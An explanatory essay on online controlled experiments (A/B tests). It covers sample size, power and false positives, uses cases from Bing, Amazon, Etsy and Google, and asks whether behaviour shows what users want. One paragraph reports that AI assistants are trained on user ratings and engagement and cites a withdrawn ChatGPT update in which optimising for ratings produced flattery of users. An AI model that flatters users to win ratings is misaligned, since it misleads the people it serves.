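# Online controlled experiments as a way to discover what users want

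## How an online experiment works and what it measures

An online controlled experiment, or A/B test, compares versions of a live product, called variants. The existing version is the control and the changed one is the treatment. A company assigns users to a variant at random, records what they do, and attributes any reliable difference in behaviour to the difference between the variants. Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each run more than 10,000 tests a year, according to *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017). Netflix tests nearly every proposed change to its product, from recommendation algorithms to payment methods (Netflix, 2024).

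*Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (Auer, Ros and colleagues, 2021) traces the academic discussion of online experiments to 2007, when Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft published a guide to running them. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 141 studies and found that companies mostly test algorithms, visual elements and workflows.

Companies like the method because it settles arguments that the most senior person would otherwise decide. Senior people are often wrong. For example, managers at Microsoft's search engine Bing left a small change to ad headlines in a backlog for six months before a test showed that it was worth over $100 million a year. But an A/B test measures behaviour, and people do not always behave as they would want to on reflection. This difference matters more now that developers also tune AI assistants on behavioural data.

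### From a proposal to a launch decision

Imagine an online shop where 5% of visitors buy something. A designer proposes a notice on each product page that tells visitors how few items remain in stock. She thinks it will raise sales, but a colleague thinks it will annoy people. To find out, the shop's engineers build the notice and show it to half the visitors.

Software decides which version of the page, or variant, each visitor sees. It puts an identifier, such as an account number, through a hash function, a fixed calculation whose output looks random, and the output determines the variant. Because the same identifier always gives the same output, a returning visitor sees the same variant. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the subject, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) require the assignment to be persistent in this way and also independent, meaning that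 knowing one user's variant doesn't help predict another's. Persistence is hard to achieve because many sites recognise a visitor only by a cookie, a small file in the browser. Somebody who looks at a coat on her phone and buys it on her laptop then counts as two people and may see both variants.

The site then logs the pages each visitor views, the links they click, their purchases, and the time of each event. These raw logs need cleaning. Kohavi and Thomke note that more than half of the requests that reach Bing come from bots, and Amazon found that a few library accounts with enormous book orders could skew a whole test.

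Analysts also check that each group is the expected size. Kohavi and Thomke describe a test that was meant to split users evenly but ended with 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 500,000 tests, so something had probably removed users from one group. Such a fault often makes the result worthless. Microsoft's teams find such mismatches about once a week.

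The analysts use the clean logs to compute metrics for each user, such as whether they bought anything, how much they spent and how often they returned. The treatment effect is the average of a metric in the treatment group minus its average in the control group. If 5.25% of visitors buy with the notice and 5% buy without it, the estimated effect is 0.25 percentage points, a relative increase of 5%. The shop then launches the notice, drops it or tries another version. Kohavi, Tang and Xu advise companies to weigh the estimated effect alongside other evidence when making this decision, including surveys and the cost of maintaining the new code.

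### Why the assignment has to be random

If the shop instead added the notice for everyone and compared this month's sales with last month's, it couldn't separate the effect of the notice from the effects of other changes, such as paydays, the weather or a competitor running out of coats. An advertising study at Yahoo shows how large the error can be. Researchers there estimated from observational data that display ads raised searches for a brand by between 871% and 1,198%. A controlled experiment found an increase of 5.4%. The observational estimate was too high because it included the effects of other things that had changed during the period.

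Comparing people who use a feature with people who don't is also an unreliable way to measure the feature's effect. For example, Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, but the crashes and errors don't cause them to stay. Heavy users see more errors because they use the product more, and they are also less likely to cancel.

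Random assignment removes both problems. Both groups visit the shop over the same period, with the same paydays and weather, and each contains about the same mix of heavy and light users, rich and poor, patient and impatient. This holds even for traits that nobody recorded. Only the notice differs systematically between the groups, so it must have caused any gap in purchases larger than chance would produce. For this to work, the variants must run at the same time. Their proportions must also stay fixed, as Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) stress in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*. If the shop showed the notice to a tenth of its visitors on weekdays and half of them at weekends, the treatment group would contain too many weekend shoppers.

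The comparison also requires that the variant one user sees doesn't affect other users. The imaginary shop doesn't meet this condition, because both groups buy from the same stock. If the notice prompts people to buy the last coats, visitors in the control group find none left, their purchases fall, and the notice looks more effective than it is. Kohavi and Longbotham list social networks, video calls and two-sided marketplaces among the settings where such interference is likely. Companies have workarounds, such as assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same variant.

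### How many users a test needs

Even two groups that see identical pages will not buy at exactly the same rate. The shop needs enough visitors to tell a real effect from this noise, and a rule of thumb gives the number:

n = 16 × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of users in each variant, σ² is the variance of the metric (how much it differs from user to user) and δ is the smallest difference the shop wants to detect. For a yes-or-no metric with rate p, the variance is p × (1 − p). A 5% purchase rate therefore has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The shop wants to detect a rise from 5% to 5.25%, so δ is 0.0025 and δ² is 0.00000625. The rule gives 16 × 0.0475 / 0.00000625 = 121,600 users per variant, or 243,200 in all.

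With groups of that size, the shop expects 6,080 purchases in the control group and, if the notice works as hoped, 6,384 in the treatment group, which is 304 more. Chance also moves the gap between the groups, typically by about 107 purchases in either direction (one standard error). By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant if a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur no more than 5% of the time when the change has no effect. In this test, that requires a gap of about 211 purchases (1.96 standard errors) or more.

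Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Suppose the notice adds 304 purchases on average. Chance will sometimes shrink the observed gap, but the gap will still exceed the 211 needed for significance about 80% of the time, so the test has 80% power. In the other 20% of tests, the shop would get no significant result even though the notice works.

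*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) shows how the number 16 follows from these two conventions. The standard error of the difference between two groups of size n is σ√(2/n). The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference, δ, has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives 15.68 × σ² / δ², and practitioners round 15.68 up to 16.

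The number of users needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so small effects take many more users to detect. The shop needs 30,400 users per variant to detect a rise to 5.5%, but 486,400 to detect a rise to 5.125%. The largest companies can therefore find improvements that a small shop never could, but a statistically significant improvement at a large company may be very small. The choice of metric matters too. A change in whether people buy is usually easier to detect than a change in how much they spend, because spending varies far more between people.

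Kohavi and colleagues describe a test that had far too few users. GuessTheTest, a website that publishes A/B test case studies, reported that a new page design had raised conversions (the share of visitors who do what the page is for) by 337%. The new design had 12 conversions among 75 visitors, and the old one had 3 among 82. Detecting even a 10% relative improvement over the old design's conversion rate would take 41,642 users per variant. With about 80 per variant, the chance of detecting it was 3%. Kohavi and colleagues had worked on tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a gain anywhere near 337%. In a test this small, a difference can reach statistical significance only if it greatly exaggerates the true effect, so a company can learn very little about the size of the effect from a significant result.

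The GuessTheTest result had a p-value of 0.009, which means that if the change had no effect, there would be a 0.9% chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed. Many people misread a p-value as the probability that the change has no effect, given the result. Kohavi and colleagues found this mistake in the documentation of testing software and in books on the subject. Calculating the probability that a change has no effect also requires knowing how often the company's ideas work.

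### Which number decides

A single test can produce hundreds of metrics. Even if the change has no effect, about one in twenty will be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance, and a team that can choose among them afterwards will nearly always find one that suggests success. Companies therefore agree beforehand on an overall evaluation criterion, the metric or weighted set of metrics they will use to judge the experiment. It has to respond within a week or two and still predict what the company cares about in the long run. Profit doesn't meet the second requirement, because a shop can increase this week's profit by raising prices but lose customers over the following months.

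A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse, even if the deciding metric improves. When Bing tested ads with extra links to the advertiser's site, revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user experience fell. The team cut the number of ads to make room for the links and kept most of the benefit, tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

Most deciding metrics are proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for something that is slow or hard to measure. A search company cannot observe whether people found what they needed, so it counts how often they come back. A proxy can mislead in the short run, when users may click on a new button because it is new or avoid it until they get used to it. To detect slow effects, some companies keep a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old version for months after everyone else has moved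 to the new one.

These numbers are usually averages over everyone in the test, and an average can hide opposite effects in different groups. Suppose that half of the shop's visitors are new and half are regulars. If the notice raises purchases among new visitors by 1 percentage point and lowers them among regulars by half a point, the average effect is the same 0.25 points as before, and the shop would launch a change that makes regulars buy less. At Microsoft, a change to Bing looked harmful overall because a bug had made the search results impossible to click in one browser, Internet Explorer 7. Among all other users, the effect was positive. Testing tools can break results down by country, age or browser and raise an alert when a change harms one group, but only if there is data to identify that group. An experiment can't measure the effect on a single person, because each person sees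 only one version.

### Three meanings of "what users want"

Suppose the notice raises the purchase rate to 5.25%, the test had enough users, and no guardrail metric fell. Do the shop's customers want the notice?

Whether an A/B test shows what users want depends on what "want" means. It can mean what people choose, as when a visitor sees a notice that two coats are left and buys one. It can mean what they say they prefer, and the same visitor might say in a survey that she dislikes such notices. It can also mean what they endorse on reflection, called their reflective preference. A month later, she may be glad that the notice hurried her into buying the coat, or she may wish it hadn't. These three can disagree in any combination, and the A/B test records only her choice.

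Revealed preference is the assumption that people's choices show what they want, so a company can infer what users want from what they choose. There are good reasons to make this assumption. Survey answers commit people to nothing, and people are often poor judges of what they will do, whereas a purchase costs money and a visit takes time. The assumption is weakest when people choose out of habit or impulse, with bad information, or because they have no alternative. Economists have built formal models of people whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences.

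Practitioners often assume, without saying so, that what users do shows what they want. Kohavi and Longbotham quote the analytics writer Avinash Kaushik, who said from his experience of testing that companies are mostly wrong "about what a customer wants", although the tests he had in mind measured what customers did. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a rise in the number of days on which people use a site as "a great outcome". They also warn against chasing revenue alone, and the return visits they favour are a better guide than clicks, because people have some time between visits to notice whether a site served them well. But a return visit is still a choice, and people also return out of habit.

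Each visitor in an A/B test gets one version, usually without knowing that another exists, and chooses what to do on it but doesn't choose between A and B. A higher purchase rate with the notice means that more people buy coats when they see it. To conclude that people also prefer the page with the notice, the shop has to assume that people like a page better if they buy more on it.

The purchase rate also doesn't show why more people bought. Auer and colleagues point out that it is hard to explain a controlled experiment's results from the experiment alone, and recommend adding interviews and other qualitative methods. Here the reason is most of what matters. The notice could have produced the same 304 extra purchases whether it gave useful information to people who already wanted a coat and would have been sorry to miss it, or rushed people who would otherwise have decided against buying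 one.

### Where user behaviour enters the training of an assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model trained to predict text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company then trains it on examples of ideal responses and afterwards applies reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements, typically pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Developers can also use live user signals as a training reward, including thumbs up or down, continued conversation, regenerated answers and return visits. These signals can also influence training less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model in production whose developers used predictions of whether a user would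 continue the conversation or give a thumbs up to select training examples, and left the use of these predictions in reinforcement learning as an open problem. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for learning from what users write in their conversations with a model. User signals can also affect which model a company launches, when it runs an A/B test of a finished model against the current one and chooses between them based on users' ratings or return visits. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, describes a case in which user ratings influenced both training and the launch decision. Using a signal as a training reward changes the assistant itself, over thousands of small steps, towards whatever earns that signal, while a launch test can only pick between existing versions.

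## Cases where experiments contradicted the designers

Advocates of A/B testing have always relied on examples. In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) call examples one of the best ways to win people over. They recall that public examples were once hard to find, but companies have since published many. In a typical case, staff were confident about a change, but a test showed that users didn't behave as expected. Such cases are good evidence that staff misjudge behaviour. How much they show about what users want depends on the metric, which was ad revenue in some cases and purchases or completed searches in others.

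### Ads on Bing and MSN

In 2012, a Bing employee suggested making the headlines of ads longer. The change needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but it was one of hundreds of proposals, and managers left it in a backlog for six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue in the treatment group rose so fast that within hours it set off an alert for results that are too good to be true. These alerts usually mean a bug, but this time there wasn't one. Kohavi and Thomke report that the change raised revenue by 12%, more than any other idea in Bing's history, without worsening the key measures of user experience.

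So the managers were wrong about revenue, but it is less clear that they were wrong about users. Some people probably clicked because the longer headline told them that the ad had what they were looking for, while others may have mistaken the ad for an ordinary search result. Search engines generally charge advertisers for each click, so Bing earns the same from both. *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014*, by Edelman, describes how Google made the coloured background behind its ads paler and then replaced it with a small "Ad" label, which made ads much easier to confuse with other results. Kohavi and Thomke note that people also click on more ads when the ordinary results are less relevant, as happened during a ranking bug at Bing. The steady user-experience metrics in the headline test make obvious harm unlikely, but they don't show that anybody wanted longer headlines.

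Bing's test of extra links in ads is slightly better evidence of what users want, because the team kept the total space for ads constant. The links let a loan company, for example, send people straight to a page for comparing rates instead of its home page. They also made each ad larger, and Bing's staff knew that giving more of the screen to ads annoys users and drives some of them away. The team was divided over the idea. It offset the larger size by showing fewer ads, which ruled out the easiest way to raise revenue at users' expense. It is plausible that people who wanted to compare rates were glad to skip the home page, but the extra revenue, more than $50 million a year, can't confirm that.

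Microsoft's marketing team wanted to add three shopping offers to the MSN home page as ads, and expected them to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues tested the offers on 5% of US users for 12 days. The share of people clicking on the page's links fell by 0.35%, and so did the number of pages each user viewed per day. To compare this loss with the ad revenue, the team put a price on each lost click, using other Microsoft sites' estimates of a visitor's value and the cost of buying the same visitor from a search engine. The lost clicks were worth more than the ad revenue, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

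Unlike in that case, users' behaviour and the company's income supported different designs on MSN's video site. When the site moved an ad from before the first video to after it, the rate at which people returned over the next six weeks rose by just over 2%, but the number of ads shown fell by more than half. The higher return rate was some evidence that users preferred the later ad, but the team judged that the extra loyalty didn't make up for the lost ads.

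### The colour of Bing's text

In 2013 Bing tested barely perceptible changes to the colours on its results page. It made the blues and greens in the titles slightly darker and the black in the captions slightly lighter. People who saw the new colours succeeded in a larger share of their searches, and those who succeeded took significantly less time. Microsoft had for years left such choices to expert designers, and the design experts were among those who doubted the results. Bing repeated the test on 32 million users and got similar results. Its analysts estimated that the new colours would raise revenue by more than $10 million a year.

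The colour test is better evidence about what users want, although the headline test earned about ten times as much. A person who searches for a train timetable has a goal of her own before she sees the page. She would choose to find the timetable sooner, would say so if asked, and is unlikely to regret it later. A click on an ad doesn't show that the user already had a goal, because the advertiser may have supplied it. The main weakness of the colour test is that it still measures success by a proxy, based on what people do on the page.

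### Recommendations in Amazon's shopping cart

A purchase is harder to dismiss as an accident than a click, because the buyer spends money. Greg Linden (2006), in *Early Amazon: Shopping cart recommendations*, describes a feature he built as an engineer at Amazon that suggested additional items based on what was in a customer's cart. Most colleagues liked the prototype. A senior vice-president in marketing firmly opposed it because he thought it might distract people from checking out, and online shoppers already abandon their carts far more often than people in a supermarket queue do. Linden's superiors forbade him to work on it further.

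Linden prepared a test anyway. The vice-president was angry when he found out, but even top executives at Amazon found it hard to block a test. The vice-president's objection was sensible, and a test was a fair way to settle it, because sales would have fallen if the suggestions had put enough people off checking out. But the suggestions raised sales so much that Amazon was losing a noticeable amount of money by not having them, and the company hurried to launch them.

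Linden gives no figures, and he was recalling an argument that he had won. He compares the feature to the sweets beside a supermarket till, and says the opportunity was to "personalize impulse buys". Even if his account is accurate, impulse buys are weak evidence of what customers want on reflection. A customer with a torch in her cart will probably be grateful for a suggestion to buy batteries. Another may spend £15 on a gadget that he never takes out of the box. Both purchases count equally towards sales, though data on returned goods might have helped to tell them apart.

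### Infinite scroll at Etsy

Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, replaced its pages of search results with infinite scroll, in which more items load as the user moves down the page. The search team was sure the redesign would win. Dan McKinley says in his 2012 talk *Continuous Experimentation* that the team thought it obvious that people would be better off seeing more items faster, partly because of Google's findings about its own search engine. The team designed and built the whole feature before testing it.

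People with infinite scroll saw fewer items than the control group, clicked on fewer, saved fewer as favourites and bought fewer through search. The team assumed it had missed some bugs and spent a month looking for them. It broke the results down by browser and location, and sent someone to a public library to try the site on a very old computer. It found a few bugs, but none explained the result.

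The team then tested the two assumptions behind the project. It varied the number of results on an ordinary page to see whether more items helped. With more results, very slightly more people reached an item's page, but purchases didn't change. The team also deliberately slowed the search down to see whether speed mattered, and shoppers behaved just as before. Etsy abandoned infinite scroll.

Several metrics fell together, including saves and purchases from search, which take more thought than clicks. This is fairly convincing evidence that infinite scroll made Etsy's search less useful. But people in the treatment group didn't buy less overall. They stopped using search to find items and found them in other ways, so there is little sign that anyone left without what they came for.

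Results like these don't always carry over to other sites. Kohavi and Thomke report that each 100-millisecond difference in loading speed changed Bing's revenue by 0.6%, whereas McKinley saw no effect of speed on Etsy's shoppers. Microsoft and Etsy also got opposite results from opening links in new tabs. At MSN, a test on about a million UK visitors opened Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, in a new tab instead of replacing the home page, and clicks on the home page rose by 8.9% per user. One European site manager wrote that the whole team had rejected this idea and changed its mind when the report arrived. A later test on 2.7 million US users produced similar results. Some of Etsy's staff also wanted new tabs, because they opened items that way themselves, but when Etsy tried it, 70% more people left the site after getting a new tab. Etsy repeated the test and got the same result.

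McKinley's explanation is that ordinary shoppers are less comfortable with tabs than Etsy's employees are. The choice of metric may also matter. If the MSN home page stays open behind someone's email, she will see it again when she closes the email and may click on something. That click counts as engagement even if she didn't want the page to stay open.

### Google's shades of blue

Google's test of different shades of blue may be the most famous A/B test, and accounts of it disagree. In one, from a press report quoted in kottke.org's *posts about Doug Bowman*, a designer named Jamie Divine had picked a blue that everyone on his team liked. A product manager then tried a greener shade on a toolbar, and people clicked on it more. Marissa Mayer, a Google executive, first chose a blue halfway between the two, then asked for a test of 41 gradations.

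Dan Cobley, the managing director of Google UK, gave a different account in 2014, in which a slightly purpler blue beat a slightly greener one for the links in ads. Fortune (2016) quotes him describing "1%" experiments, in which Google showed a shade to 1% of users. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google tests turning search results from blue to black*, Cobley said the winning shade brought in an extra $200 million a year. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work, or different tests.

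The $200 million figure comes from remarks Cobley made at a law firm's event, not from a published experimental result. Manchester Digital's *Why Google has 200m reasons to put engineers over designers* reports the remarks, and gives the sum in dollars in one paragraph and in pounds in another. Comparing 41 shades also makes it easy to overestimate how good the winner is. Even if all 41 were equally good, the top scorer would be about two standard errors above the average by chance. Google may well have allowed for this by testing the winning shade again, but Cobley's remarks don't make clear whether it did.

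Cobley said that Google had learned which blues people "liked the most, demonstrated by how much they clicked on them". This treats clicks as revealed preference, which isn't very believable here, because few people care which of two nearly identical blues a link has. The purpler shade more likely made the ads easier to notice or to mistake for ordinary links. This case has the largest reported revenue of all the cases here, but it probably has the least to do with what users wanted.

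Douglas Bowman, Google's first visual designer, resigned in 2009 and cited the 41 blues in his farewell post, *Goodbye, Google*. He had also recently had to prove whether a border should be three, four or five pixels wide. He objected to the effect on the people doing the work. Google had gone seven years without a classically trained designer, he wrote, and without a senior person who understands design, a company runs out of reasons for its decisions. It then turns to data every time, the data becomes a "crutch", and nobody makes a daring choice. Bowman didn't claim that Google had chosen the wrong blue. He conceded that he couldn't point to any loss of money or users, and said he couldn't fault the company for relying on data.

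Irene Au, Google's director of user experience, praised Bowman's work but defended the company's "culture of experimentation" in TechRadar's *The secrets of Google's design team*. She said Google often tries designs on users and bases its decisions on how the designs perform. Her reply and Cobley's $200 million both support testing as a way to choose a blue. But Bowman complained that choosing a blue had taken the place of more interesting work, and the revenue has little bearing on that complaint.

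### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

The companies in these stories run thousands of tests a year, and their staff write about the ones that surprised them. Kohavi and Thomke report that only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing have positive results, so large wins like the Bing headlines are very unusual. The selection also makes designers look worse than they are, because tests that confirm their expectations are less interesting to write about. Kohavi and Thomke advise judging the value of an experiment by the gap between the expected and actual results. That is a reasonable way for a company to decide what it has learned, but examples chosen this way will be the ones where people were most wrong. Most of the detailed reports also come from people who ran testing programmes, as Kohavi did at Microsoft, and wanted other teams to adopt them.

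A surprising result is also more likely than a dull one to be a mistake. Experimenters call this Twyman's law: any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. The reason is that large effects are rare. If one change in 1,000 really raises revenue by 10% or more, and one test in 100 has a fault, such as double-counted sales, that produces a false gain of the same size, then 1,000 tests will produce about one real gain and ten false ones. A gain that large is therefore ten times as likely to come from a fault as from the change being tested. Bing's "too good to be true" alert automates this reasoning.

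The best protection against a false result is to repeat the test. Microsoft repeated its tests of the text colours and the new tabs, which makes those results more credible than most, but it did so with its own users and software. Outside researchers can't repeat tests on Bing or Amazon because they have neither the users nor the code. The public evidence for Amazon's cart recommendations and Google's $200 million consists of what Linden and Cobley said.

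### What a test leaves to designers

Bowman's objection would stand even if all these results were correct, because a test can only rank versions that somebody has already built. The property site MSN Real Estate once tested six designs for its "Find a home" box. Before the test, the agency that drew them held a contest to guess the winner, and three of the 21 participants got it right. Random guessing would have produced three or four correct answers. The winning design raised the site's referral income by almost 10%. This was a good argument for running the test, but a designer still had to think of the winning version. If all six had been bad, the test would have identified the least bad one without showing how to design a better one.

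Testing also favours small steps. A small change takes little work to build, and if the metric moves, the team knows what moved it. A redesign alters dozens of things at once. Some of them will be broken at first, and regular users have to relearn the page, so a redesign can lose its first test even if a finished version would have been better. Some changes also work only in combination. Suppose an online shop would sell 3% more with both larger photos and shorter descriptions, but either change alone would lower sales by 1%. A team that tests one change at a time will correctly find that each lowers sales, reject both, and keep a page that no single change can improve, although a better one exists.

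As with the stock notice, an experiment doesn't show why a winning change worked, and the team needs to know why to decide what to build next. Kohavi and Thomke illustrate this with the history of scurvy. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared six possible cures and found that oranges and lemons worked. He thought the acid was responsible, so he heated the juice to make a concentrate that would keep, which destroyed the vitamin C. The Royal Navy didn't eliminate the disease until it issued unheated lemon juice about 50 years later.

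Kohavi and Thomke agree that companies should look for causes, but they think a company can act before it finds one. Bing's darker blues helped people search, even though no established theory of colour explains why. A company can also run further tests to check a proposed explanation, as Etsy did when it slowed down its search. If the team had run its two simple follow-up tests first, it could have avoided the work of building infinite scroll.

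Experimenters can also point to bold changes that companies have tested. In *At Booking.com, Innovation Means Constant Failure*, Kenny (2019) discusses with Thomke a risky landing page change that Booking.com tested during a busy travel season, with the support of its chief executive, Gillian Tans. Microsoft spent more than $25 million adding a pane of Facebook and Twitter content to Bing's results, and tests found negligible gains in engagement and revenue. Kohavi and Thomke conclude that most progress online comes from hundreds or thousands of minor improvements. A designer could reply that a company whose methods suit minor improvements would see this pattern. The Bing pane is also an awkward example for the experimenters, because Microsoft had already paid for it when it learned that users had little interest.

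McKinley recommends dividing a large change into parts. Etsy wanted to remove a dropdown menu that over five years had come to control several kinds of search. The team replaced its functions one at a time, in ten or fifteen releases, and measured each. When it gave people a new way to narrow a search to vintage goods, sales of those goods rose by almost 4% without the menu. A search box on the item pages did badly, so the team removed it. McKinley thinks nobody would have noticed the problem in a single large release. This approach answers much of Bowman's complaint, because the team started with an ambitious design and used tests to get there. However, it works only if each part is useful by itself, and it wouldn't help the shop with the photos and descriptions. McKinley accepts that companies sometimes have to take a big risk.

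Interviews can supply ideas that behavioural data would not. Jane Justice Leibrock, a researcher at Facebook, describes in *User Experience Lab* (2013) how she helped to redesign the site's News Feed. Users kept complaining that their feeds were cluttered. When Leibrock asked what they would remove, they named kinds of story rather than parts of the layout, such as posts from pages, updates about songs and games, and notices that a friend had liked something. These were the stories people clicked on most, so click data alone would have suggested keeping them. She then gave people printed stories from their own feeds and asked them to sort the interesting ones into piles by what they liked about them. The piles helped the team decide which separate feeds to offer, including one for pages and people that users followed because of their interests.

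Facebook tested its March 2013 News Feed redesign but never fully launched it. Adweek's *Why Facebook Scrapped Its March 2013 News Feed Redesign* (2014) gives two conflicting explanations. The designer and blogger Dustin Curtis, citing people he had spoken to, wrote that the new feed worked so well that users no longer needed to browse the rest of the site, so they saw fewer ads. Julie Zhuo, Facebook's director of product design, replied that the redesign would have increased revenue. She said Facebook dropped it because it was worse for sharing and conversation, it worked badly on the small screens that many people have, and most people who saw it said they didn't like it more than the old one. Curtis's account implies that Facebook gave up a design that got people what they came for too quickly, while Zhuo's implies that the test exposed a design that suited people with large, expensive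 monitors like her own. Time spent on the site could have fallen in either case.

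## How often ideas succeed, and whether anyone can predict it

Famous experiments are a biased sample because people retell the ones with surprising results. A success rate, the share of tested ideas that improve the metric they were meant to improve, avoids this bias by including tests with unsurprising results. Most published rates lie between 8% and 33%. They come from a small group of people, and some are closer to impressions than counts, but they consistently indicate that most ideas fail. Attempts to predict individual results have mostly been unsuccessful.

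### Where the figures come from

The best-known estimate comes from Microsoft, where about a third of the ideas tested in well-run experiments improved the key metric they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it worse. Kohavi and colleagues published this estimate in 2009, in the paper that described the MSN tests. Microsoft's experimentation team had run only 54 experiments on its platform by then, 44 of them in the latest financial year, so the estimate probably rests on a few dozen tests. Kohavi and Thomke repeated it in 2017, when the company was running thousands of experiments a year. In Lenny's Podcast's *The ultimate guide to A/B testing* (2023), Kohavi warned listeners not to take the 66% failure rate as exact.

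In the same interview he put Bing's failure rate at around 85%. That fits the 10% to 20% rate of positive results that he and Thomke gave for Bing and Google.

*Uncontrolled*, a book by the entrepreneur Jim Manzi, says that Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009 and that about 10% of them led to business changes. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) quotes this passage, and a review of Manzi's book on a World Bank blog attributes both numbers to Google itself. *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas*, by Colson, Sibley and Spiegel, cites a 2020 book by Thomke for the claim that as many as 96.1% of Google's ideas fail to produce positive results, which would mean that as few as 3.9% succeed. Both figures could be right, because a company may launch a change that improved no metric, perhaps because it simplifies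 the code, and that would count as a business change but not as a positive result.

The Airbnb figure comes from Kohavi, who ran the company's search team. He told Lenny's Podcast that the team ran about 250 experiments and that 92% of them failed to improve their target metric. AB Tasty, which sells testing software, reports this as 20 successes out of 250 ideas and says the successes together raised bookings by 6%. That is an average of about 0.3% per success.

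Other figures have weaker support. The Netflix figure comes from a 2007 book by Mike Moran, who wrote that the company considers 90% of what it tries to be wrong. Nobody has published a count to support this figure, and there may not have been one.

Recent papers mostly repeat these numbers. Kohavi and Chen wrote in 2024 that success rates of 10% to 20% are the most common. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a median of 10% across several organisations. That figure comes from the 2022 paper *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, and most of the sources for that paper's table were published between 2006 and 2020.

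### Why the rates are hard to compare

The companies may be counting different things, which is one reason not to conclude that Microsoft's designers are four times as good as Airbnb's. Kohavi distinguishes experiments from ideas. About 10% of experiments stop on the first day, usually because of a bug, and a team may revise an idea two or three times before it works. If a team tests four versions of an idea and only the last one wins, its success rate is 25% by experiments and 100% by ideas. AB Tasty wrote "ideas" when reporting Kohavi's count of experiments, and Kohavi himself switches between the words.

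Companies also differ in which ideas they test. A team that tests only the ideas it is unsure about will see a larger share of them fail than a team that tests everything, including obvious improvements. Kohavi and colleagues accept that selective testing lowers Microsoft's success rate but doubt that the effect is large, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still succeeded less than half the time.

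Selection after the test can have a far larger effect. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) analysed the case library of an agency that redesigns web pages to increase sales. Among the 337 tests with a recorded winner, the new version had won 76%. Agencies like to display their successes, and this one used a loose standard for success. When Dooskin recalculated the statistics, 44% of the winners came from tests without a significant result. A reader who relied on this library would therefore overestimate how often redesigns work.

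The age of the product also affects how often ideas succeed. Colson and colleagues compare a company to a climber in fog who can only feel whether the next step goes up or down. The closer the climber is to the summit, the fewer steps lead up. A low success rate may therefore be a sign of a good product rather than bad designers. This would explain why Bing, which hundreds of people had been tuning for years, had a lower rate than Microsoft as a whole.

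Finally, an idea counts as a success only if the test is large enough to detect its gain. Suppose the online shop with the stock notice had an idea as good as Airbnb's average success, a relative gain of 0.3%. Its purchase rate would rise from 5% to 5.015%. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, the shop would need about 34 million visitors per variant to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. It would almost certainly record the idea as a failure, while a company with enough traffic would record it as a success.

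### What a flat result means

A result that isn't statistically significant is often called flat, and about a third of experiments at Microsoft ended this way. A recent set of tests on rounded buttons shows why a flat result doesn't prove that users don't care.

In 2023 a marketing journal published an experiment, based on 919 visits, in which rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large sites, belonging to the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando and two Norwegian retail chains, with more than 7.1 million users in total. The rounded buttons did better by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and combining the three results gave an estimated gain of 0.21%. None of these differences, including the combined one, was statistically significant.

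These tests were easily large enough to rule out an effect anywhere near 55%, but too small to distinguish an effect of 0.21% from no effect. Even the SeaWorld test, with 2.9 million users, had only a 39% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.21%. So "flat" here means that any effect on clicks is tiny.

Users may care about the shape of a button even when a test of rounded buttons shows no change in average clicks. Some people may click more and others less, leaving the average unchanged. Or everyone may prefer the rounded buttons but click exactly as often as before, because they came to buy a ticket and would have bought it with a square button too. A flat result puts a limit on the average change in one behaviour. A company can conclude more only if it already knows that this behaviour reflects what users care about.

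### How many wins are false

Low success rates also make the successes less believable. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 truly work. With 80% power, it detects 80 of them. The other 900 do nothing, but chance will make 5% of those tests statistically significant. Half of these will look like losses and half like gains, so 2.5% of the useless ideas, or 22.5 of them, will look like wins. The company therefore sees 102.5 wins, and the share that are false is:

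0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.08) = 22%

This share, called the false positive risk, is more than four times the 5% that many people expect from a 5% significance threshold. If a third of ideas work, as at Microsoft, the same calculation gives 0.0167 / (0.0167 + 0.2667), or about 6%. A significant result from the same test is therefore more likely to be real when more of the ideas tested work.

Kohavi and colleagues made this calculation for several companies in 2022, and repeated it for tests with fewer users and so less power:

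| Share of ideas that work | False wins at 80% power | At 50% power | At 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Microsoft) | 5.9% | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| 15% (Bing) | 15.0% | 22.1% | 41.5% |
| 10% (Booking.com, Netflix, Google Ads) | 22.0% | 31.0% | 52.9% |
| 8% (Airbnb search) | 26.4% | 36.5% | 59.0% |

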